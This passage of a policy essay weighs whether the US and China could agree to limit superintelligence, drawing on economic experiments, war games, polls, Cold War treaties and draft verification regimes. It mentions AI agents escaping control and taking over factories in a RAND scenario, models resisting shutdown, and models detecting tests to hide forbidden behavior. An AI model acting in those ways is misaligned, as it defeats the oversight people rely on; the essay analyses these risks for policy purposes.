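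Unlike governments, those students couldn't negotiate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players propose a group target and pledge their own contributions before they paid, though neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips for the group, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips.

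Each student ended up with €12.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and owed €4 if nobody bought any. The €4 came out of a separate €20 that the students received for taking part. Some groups knew all these numbers. For others, a spinning wheel set the damage, the threshold or both after the students had paid.

| Experiment | What the players knew | Groups that averted the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 90% chance of loss if they missed the target | 5 of 10 |
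| Milinski and colleagues | 50% chance | 1 of 10 |
| Milinski and colleagues | 10% chance | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Threshold of 150 chips, damage of €15 | 8 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Threshold of 150 chips, damage between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, damage of €15 | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, damage between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 |

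Groups did no worse when they did not know the exact damage, but all 20 groups that did not know the threshold failed to avoid the loss. All 400 students knew that they would lose money if their group did too little. Yet 16 of those 20 groups bought so few chips that they had no chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all of them lost when the wheel was spun.

The groups that failed had pledged slightly more. With an uncertain threshold, students pledged almost 16 chips each on average and then bought about eight. Around four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged, and the only two groups that failed did so because one student in each bought far fewer. Students kept their pledges when they had a reason to and otherwise used them mostly to get other people to pay, which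 is consistent with Aumann's argument about promises.

### Why an uncertain threshold matters for superintelligence

If a group knows it needs 150 chips and has 149, one more chip costs a student €1 and saves that student €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gets back €0.20 on a €1 chip, while the whole group gains €2. The students therefore again faced a prisoner's dilemma, although they all accepted the danger.

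Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, or how much computing power it would take to build one. A government could accept that superintelligence might escape human control and still reason that the next model, slightly larger than the last, almost certainly won't. Its rival could reason the same way. Each new model would look safe enough to justify the advantage it brings, including the one that escaped control.

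Governments could agree on an artificial line, such as the 10^26 computing operations in California's law. That would make it clear who was breaking the agreement, but going slightly over the line would probably be harmless, so governments would still be tempted to do it. Barrett and Dannenberg thought that a threshold would be credible only if science, rather than politics, determined it. Where science can't determine one, they recommended changing the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out of a treaty.

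The result on damage is more encouraging, because it suggests that two governments could cooperate even if neither knew exactly how bad a loss of control would be. But in the experiment even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well worth avoiding, so the result doesn't cover a government that expects an escaped system to do no more harm than an ordinary computer virus.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold at all. This supports the modest claim that governments' acceptance of the danger makes an agreement more likely, though in these games the extra cooperation was usually too small to prevent the disaster. Early warning signs might help more if they showed roughly where the threshold was.

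The students at least knew the odds, because the wheel was equally likely to stop anywhere in the range. Nobody has comparable odds for superintelligence. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes mixed evidence on whether this makes cooperation even harder. Some experimenters found that groups did worse when they didn't know the probabilities of possible thresholds, and others found no significant difference.

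### What students cannot show about states

The experimenter had created the danger, so the students had no reason to dispute it, whereas governments do dispute the danger from superintelligence. A student who held back chips gained only a few euros, but a government that wins a race to superintelligence might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. The students also had no reason to fear what others would do with the money.

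In the chip game, generous players could make up for one who gave little. That may be impossible with superintelligence, because a single laboratory could lose control of a system however careful the others were. This makes the real problem harder than the game, but the United States and China are only two players, and Barrett and Dannenberg expected larger groups to find coordination harder. Governments also deal with each other for decades, whereas these students played anonymously and only once, for real money.

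States act through leaders who answer to people at home. To approximate this, Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies dominated. A player using one contributes less than a fair share and relies on fairer players to make up the difference, which works only as long as they are willing to pay.

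Some evidence suggests that cultural differences need not prevent cooperation. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, an experiment on the same kind of problem, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if the players came from different cultures. But communication did not change how committed free riders behaved. The experimenters concluded that climate negotiators might achieve more by using existing goodwill than by trying to persuade skeptics. A diplomat who followed that advice on AI would spend less time persuading reluctant governments to admit the danger and more time working with those that already had.

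### Simulated crises

In simulations, players respond to a national security scenario instead of playing for euros, and they are sometimes officials instead of students. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. Players advised the US president as members of the National Security Council's top committee. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

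The exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew what their goals were.

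The players' preferred response to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought the United States could not do both.

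This is some of the best evidence that accepting the danger can lead to cooperation. People with government experience could have chosen confrontation, but they wanted to work with a rival once they believed an AI system had escaped. The same evidence also shows how easily the escape could have led toward war, which is the kind of mistake an incident channel could prevent.

But the designers told the players in the second turn who was responsible, which was the hardest question, and the players had no reason to doubt the answer. Real officials might wait months for an answer and then not believe it. Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have accepted an American offer of cooperation, or whether the Americans would have trusted its reply.

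The players were also cooperating after a disaster had already happened, when many of them thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. A treaty to prevent loss of control would require governments to cooperate before a disaster had proved the danger, and to give something up to do so. The exercise didn't test whether the players would do that. RAND plans to run a scenario many more times before it judges which policies are best.

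In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018, players act as rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, or as rival companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. The organizers who ran 43 games over four years recalled that players often made international agreements but found it hard to make them last. This is an impression from experienced observers rather than a controlled comparison, and the rules affect what they saw. The players' attempts to make agreements are more informative than their racing, which is expected because everyone in the game is trying to build radically transformative AI.

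The simulations that involved the most serving officials took place in Europe. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers in an AI crisis. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, designed the exercises to familiarize officials with the risks. Officials can respond sensibly to a scripted crisis without believing that it is likely to happen.

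### What the public fears

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, found that about eight in ten US adults, including most people in both parties, think it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI remains under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

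The poll asked how important each goal was, so respondents didn't have to choose between human control and beating China. The phrase "human control" is also as ambiguous in a poll as in a speech. One person quoted in the article thought of the *Terminator* films, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Only the second option is close to loss of control, and the share who fear it may be higher than 33%, because people who chose misuse may fear both.

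Other polls that month found similar worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed rather than stopped. In another poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of people saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. All of these polls came soon after the summer's incidents and the AI executives' warnings, so some of the fear may fade.

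Many Americans also say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." In a separate question, 30% said US companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said companies should slow down. But neither question mentioned China. Some respondents might change their minds if they thought a Chinese company would take the lead, while others might support even stricter limits if China accepted them too.

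Chinese survey respondents are much more positive about AI than American ones. In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of people in China said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to Lawfare. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which over 85% of people in China and under 45% in the United States saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. In a University College London survey, fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents were worried about AI destroying jobs, according to South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026).

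None of those figures measures fear of losing control of AI. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think there is a small chance of catastrophe. Asterisk also warns that optimism and fear can be hard to tell apart among people who lived through China's mass layoffs in the 1990s, since both would make someone hurry to learn the new technology.

In a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, about 61% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26% thought it would be safe either way. But the students worried less about existential risk from AI than about its use for surveillance or misinformation, and less about AI overall than about nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Some of them may well become officials, but they are not typical of the Chinese public.

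Public opinion is a poor guide to what the American or Chinese government accepts. Most Americans are worried about AI, but their president mocks people who worry. Most people in China seem enthusiastic about AI, but official committees there write about models that resist being shut down, so Chinese officials are a little less likely to be raising the danger just to please the public. American opinion could matter more once there is an agreement, because voters who care about human control could help hold a president to it.

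### What officials privately believe

Some experts who talk to both sides believe that the concern is shared. One participant wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that many Chinese and American experts have similar worries about where AI is heading, regardless of political differences, and that their discussions include loss of control. This testimony is useful, but people who attend such meetings are probably more worried than most of their colleagues, and few of them make policy.

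None of these surveys measured what serving officials privately believe about losing control of superintelligence, and officials have reasons to overstate or understate their fear in public. An anonymous survey that asked officials in Washington and Beijing the same questions would be more informative than another poll of the public. It could ask how likely they think an AI system is to permanently escape human control within ten years, and whether they would accept a limit on their own country's laboratories if the other country accepted it too. Publishing the answers could also help create common knowledge, if each government believed the other's officials had answered honestly.

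## Past dangers that rival governments recognised together

Historians can compare what earlier governments said about a shared danger with what they were secretly doing, but nobody can yet check what today's officials privately believe about superintelligence. In five twentieth-century cases, rival governments acknowledged the same danger. In one case the attempt at agreement failed, in another a government cheated on the treaty from the start, and the other three turned out better.

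### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, with inspections to protect countries that complied. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the six sponsors of the resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), which passed by 47 votes to none. No joint text on losing control of AI has gone nearly as far as this resolution, yet the negotiations that followed it had failed by the end of the year.

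A group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first detailed American plan. They assumed that inspections alone would not work, and proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The authority would have spread the plants across many countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement broke down.

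President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto, and an early survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. "Terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb," he told the commission in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

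Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

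The order mattered because Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal its uranium before the Americans gave up any bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: the Americans' uncertainty about how far its scientists had got and about how much uranium it had. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have helped, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to attack.

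Each side also had military reasons to want the bomb. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on atomic weapons to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Stalin started a crash program to build one in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies while that program continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. A government's public support for inspections is therefore weak evidence that it would submit to them.

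The American and Soviet governments knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but neither was very afraid of an arms race. Stalin thought he could catch up. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart. Two American government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe list much greater concern about an arms race as one of the few changes that might have saved international control. This lends some support to the view that recognition matters, provided that governments recognise the right danger.

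Fear of the bomb also led some people away from negotiation. While only the United States had atomic weapons, several American generals favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting them. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist views, wanted the United States to threaten war. Someone who thinks a rival's technology could destroy civilization may conclude that the rival must be stopped, rather than that both sides should hold back.

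### The 1985 statement and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), they also promised not to seek military superiority and called for early progress toward an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles. Two years later, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

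Both leaders' countries had acknowledged the danger years earlier, which weakens what looks like the best precedent for the hopeful claim about superintelligence. In 1981, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. Reagan began using his own sentence in public in 1982. He had already proposed eliminating the missiles in November 1981, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. But Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, and American missiles went into Western Europe as planned.

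By 1987, Moscow could get rid of American missiles by giving up its own. Gorbachev, who had come to power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, and he stopped insisting that Reagan first limit his missile defense program. The treaty was also easier for both countries to accept because they kept nuclear missiles on submarines and bombers and long-range missiles on land. The Soviet Union even agreed to destroy more missiles than the United States, 1,846 compared with 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

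The Geneva meeting may still have helped, though perhaps more by letting the two leaders get to know each other than through its famous statement against nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that collects declassified documents, judged that the meeting mattered mainly as a learning experience. When describing the result at home, Gorbachev emphasized the statement, while Reagan emphasized that he had not given up missile defense.

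Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles, visit bases at short notice and monitor the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock. Inspections ended in May 2001. From at least 2013, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The alleged violations came after the inspections had stopped, but relations between the two countries had also become much worse by then.

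### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969, the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons program, and then destroyed its stockpile. This sacrifice signalled sincerity, though it was a fairly small one for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Britain proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then helped the United States write the final text. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says the two governments removed Britain's provisions for on-site inspection and its ban on research.

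In April 1972, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which called the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind." By then, the Soviet leadership had approved a very large expansion of its own program. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of which were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

The United States destroyed its entire stockpile of biological weapons, but American agencies had told Soviet intelligence, through a double agent, that the program was secretly continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that this did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book he co-wrote, says the disinformation may have reinforced an existing Soviet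 belief that the Americans had never stopped. If so, destroying the stockpile did not create common knowledge that the American program had ended.

The Soviet biological weapons program continued even after a fatal accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries had little proof of the program's size until one of its laboratory directors defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials then asked Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to shut it down, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Russia admitted the violation in 1992, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

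The same Soviet leadership that kept an illegal biological weapons programme carried out the INF Treaty. The Politburo was discussing the programme by November 1986, 13 months before Gorbachev signed the treaty. The INF Treaty provided for inspections, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, but this doesn't fully explain why the Soviet government complied with only one of them. Missiles are also easier to count than germs, and a fermenter that makes anthrax can also make vaccine. The Soviet government may also have accepted inspections of its missiles because it had already decided to give them up.

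### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments including the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged the danger in the Vienna Convention of March 1985, but promised no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut the main CFCs by half by the end of the century, and they later decided to phase them out.

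Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will act on superintelligence without waiting for a disaster. But CFCs were fairly easy to give up. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the replacements. American government economists estimated that the cuts would be worth far more than they cost, mainly because they would prevent deaths from skin cancer.

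Fear of losing ozone was not enough to persuade every government to join the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to help developing countries pay to switch to other chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, the kind of pressure Barrett and Dannenberg recommended after their experiments with students. A government could therefore have good reasons to join even if it cared little about ozone.

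Each country reports its own production and trade. These reports alone would be weak verification, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Countries have otherwise complied well and have stopped making almost all the chemicals the agreement covers.

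### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages. Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would remove his missiles, partly because this was faster than sending a diplomatic letter. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened in August 1963. They used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could translate the other's words carefully.

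The hotline proved useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the US aircraft flying toward the ship were going to help the crew, not to join the war.

People had suggested a hotline before 1962, but the Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to one. Agreement was easy because neither country had to give up a weapon or let in an inspector, and operators could check the line by sending test messages. The same is true of the US-China incident channel, which does not require either government to limit its AI.

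The crisis over Cuba had convinced the two governments that they needed to talk, and that summer they also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground. But the Soviet Union's retreat in the crisis convinced Moscow that it needed to catch up, so it built more missiles, and its nuclear arsenal roughly tripled by 1970.

### What the results have in common

| Case | Rivals acknowledged the danger | What followed | Verification | Kept? | What else mattered |
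|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | January 1946 | No agreement; first limits on both arsenals in 1972 | UN ownership and inspection, proposed only | – | American monopoly; Stalin's bomb program; dispute over who would disarm first |
| INF Treaty | Separately by 1982, together in November 1985 | Treaty after two years | Data exchange and on-site inspection | Largely, until disputed Russian violations | New Soviet leader; both sides kept other nuclear missiles |
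| Biological Weapons Convention | By 1971, when Moscow accepted the idea of a ban | Treaty within about a year | None | The Soviet Union cheated from the start | Low military value to the United States; ease of hiding the work |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | Binding cuts after two and a half years | National reports, checked against the air | Mostly | Substitutes; low cost; payments and trade rules |
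| Hotline | October 1962 | Direct line agreed after eight months | Test messages | Yes | Low cost; nobody gave up a weapon |

Rivals acknowledged the danger in all five cases, but one still ended in failure and another in cheating, so acknowledgment was not enough. The agreements that lasted longest either required little sacrifice or left each side about as secure as before. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like the Baruch Plan, because the leader would have to give up a possible decisive advantage and the follower would have to open its laboratories to inspection.

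Recognition of a danger does seem to have affected when governments acted. The missile crisis gave them a reason to install a hotline they could have set up earlier, and the Antarctic ozone hole added urgency to talks that had produced no cuts. These cases are consistent with the modest claim that acceptance makes an agreement more likely, but they are weaker evidence on whether it can make governments agree to something expensive.

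### How far superintelligence is comparable

People in 1946 could see photographs of Hiroshima, but no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accident risks from AI to be harder to grasp than those from nuclear weapons, and to seem more theoretical or even fantastic. The Montreal Protocol suggests that governments can act before they have proof when acting is inexpensive. Sverdlovsk is a less encouraging precedent, because the Soviet government had proof of an accident there and hid it. A full demonstration of the danger from superintelligence might also come too late for any agreement to help.

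An escaped superintelligence could harm everyone, including the country that built it. Nuclear weapons don't act against their owners, and a government that fears a rival's bombs can protect itself to some extent by building its own. Superintelligence is in this respect more like ozone loss, and the shared danger should make cooperation easier. But as in the worked model, that advantage disappears if each government thinks its own system would be safer than its rivals', a belief that no government held about its own CFCs.

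Unlike the first atomic bombs, which states built, the most advanced AI is built by private companies. Governments would have to restrain those companies through domestic law before they could keep a promise to each other, as they did with the makers of CFCs. DuPont, one of those makers, expected to have other products to sell. AI companies could sell weaker and safer systems instead of superintelligence, but they would be giving up what they see as their industry's greatest prize. When several of their leaders called for slower development in September 2026, they were asking for a bigger sacrifice than DuPont had when it supported limits on CFCs.

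The potential benefits of superintelligence are also much larger than those of CFCs or anthrax. The closest parallel is again atomic energy. People in 1946 expected it to provide cheap electricity and new medicines, so the planners wanted to control the technology instead of banning it. AI may be harder to control than atomic energy was, since companies all over the world already use and develop it.

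Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters for the INF precedent. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, more of them add little to its security, so it can scrap some with little loss. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically useful. But they think today's great powers know each other better, and have more compatible economic systems, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

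### The problem with famous cases

Historians and campaigners remember these cases because of how they ended. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI-risk campaign group ControlAI, discusses the failure of the Baruch Plan but cites the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate. A skeptic could just as easily cite the Biological Weapons Convention, because with so few cases either side can find a precedent.

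Studying only dangers that rivals acknowledged also makes it impossible to measure how much the acknowledgment helped. Measuring this would require a comparison with similar dangers that rivals denied or ignored. It would also require counting dangers that governments acknowledged but did little about, which are rarely well known because nobody drafted a treaty on them. Climate change is a partial exception. Almost every government recognized it in a 1992 treaty, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

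Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of drawing lessons from the outcome alone. Soviet officials' reasoning is harder to study because historians have published less on the Soviet side.

The sentence from 1985 offers a rough way around the selection problem, because leaders have repeated it in very different circumstances. Reagan and Gorbachev did so in 1987, at the summit where they signed the INF Treaty. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes. Eight months later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2023 Putin suspended the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. He endorsed the sentence again with Trump and Xi in November 2026. Since leaders have used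 the same words both while making arms treaties and while abandoning them, the words alone can't explain which they did.

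## Rival views of what agreement is now possible

Proposals for what the United States and China should do about superintelligence range from an alert line to a worldwide halt. Most proponents agree that superintelligence could escape human control. They disagree about how convinced governments must be of this before they can act together, and how far the two countries could trust each other's word.

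### A treaty against building superintelligence

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because the winner would lose control of it. If he is right, each of two rival governments has a selfish reason to stop its own companies, and a treaty would mainly reassure each that the other will do the same. This is the best case for a treaty because neither government would have to act against its own interests.

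*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement by four researchers at MIRI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law starts to apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about four times the limit.

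They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system. They also want to restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep making AI more capable without going over the limit.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a company elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A coalition of the two countries would therefore have to bring in everyone else, by offering security and access to AI or by imposing sanctions. As a last resort, it would disrupt projects that refused to stop.

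Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, and that inspections could leak secrets. They defend the treaty by pointing out that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power because of far smaller risks.

The best reply is that neither government behaves as if it believed the 10%. Obeying such a treaty would be a large sacrifice, so both governments would have to reach level 4 on the scale of acceptance if fear of losing control were their reason for signing. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but add that a government might support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or war. Washington and Beijing could then act on different fears, though each government's fear would still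 have to outweigh what it hoped to gain from superintelligence.

The US Senate is another obstacle. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. A less formal agreement would avoid the Senate but, like Biden's executive order, might not outlast the president who made it.

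The Harrises expect Trump and Xi to negotiate a slowdown only after a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. The players in the RAND exercise behaved in much the same way. But waiting for a disaster is a poor plan if the first serious one might be irreversible.

Some arms control scholars doubt that a treaty is the right tool. The papers collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

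An agreement on red lines would require less than a halt. It would forbid particular behavior, such as a system copying itself without permission, but companies could keep building bigger models that stayed within the lines. Governments might therefore need to reach only level 3. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026.

But red lines are harder to check than limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a model, whereas forbidden behavior may appear only after training. Even then, tests might miss the behavior if the model detects them and suppresses it.

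### What trust verification would replace

Without verification, each government would have to rely on the other's account of how many chips it has, what it uses them for and what its researchers are working on. MIRI's draft has a different method for checking each of these, and some methods would work much better than others.

Intelligence agencies and police would count the chips by combining sales records, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They could track new chips fairly easily because so few companies make them, but finding chips already sold would be harder.

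To check what the chips are doing, the coalition would require any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the inspectors' work.

The number is so small because even 16 chips could reach the banned level in roughly four years, if each performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The American chip rule of November 2026 starts at about 750 H100s, which could reach that level in a month. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's treaty would therefore have to track far smaller groups of chips than the American rule covers.

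Research is the hardest of the three to check, because a new algorithm can fit in one person's head. To check it, MIRI's draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, who would face very different risks in China and in the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times about an American suspicion that China's stated focus on practical applications might be cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere." Such a program would need a lot of chips and electricity, so counting chips would help to find it, though less so if better algorithms reduced the number of chips it needed.

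Experts disagree about whether governments could verify an agreement today. Scher and colleagues think they could, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. The disagreement may be partly about what each government would tolerate. If both allowed foreign inspectors on site, they could start with fairly simple methods; otherwise, they would have to wait for better devices.

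Fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent people work on how to monitor and verify the most advanced AI, according to *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post predicts that this number would grow a hundredfold or more after an interim deal. But a government might reasonably refuse to sign that deal until somebody had shown that verification worked.

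Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the two countries slow down together without "naively" trusting each other. Verification can replace trust about what each country is doing now, but it cannot show what a government will do next year. A government with a large stock of chips could leave the treaty and resume training within days.

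### Steps that need no shared view of superintelligence

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, favors incident alerts, common terms and shared testing. The American consultant Paul Triolo has a similar plan for alerts and suggested to VOA that existing AI safety institutes could run them. It helps that someone in Liu's position and an American consultant want much the same thing, though neither speaks for his government.

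The best argument for narrow steps is in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, by Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism. He thinks some AI dangers would harm both the United States and China whichever of them built the system, and that neither can fully protect itself alone. They can therefore cooperate on those dangers while competing on everything else, without a common political system or much trust. He wants senior officials to meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland. Bishop wrote the proposal with help from OpenAI's Astra model because he thinks AI "should have a say."

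A common definition of loss of control would be useful because each government would at least know which danger the other had admitted. Shared tests would help more, since neither country would have to take the other's word for the results.

One objection to narrow steps is that they do not slow work on superintelligence. A government could report every incident on time and still build it. Officials might also treat the alert line as proof that they had dealt with the problem, even though it is used only after an accident has happened.

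The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Neither government would have to promise a slowdown, but both would be better prepared for one if they later wanted it. The recommendation followed an open letter in July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

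Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, said that nobody should expect a treaty, but it urged the two governments to share their concerns about loss of control and start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Neither government has disclosed that they did either of these things.

### Why an alert line can work where a limit cannot

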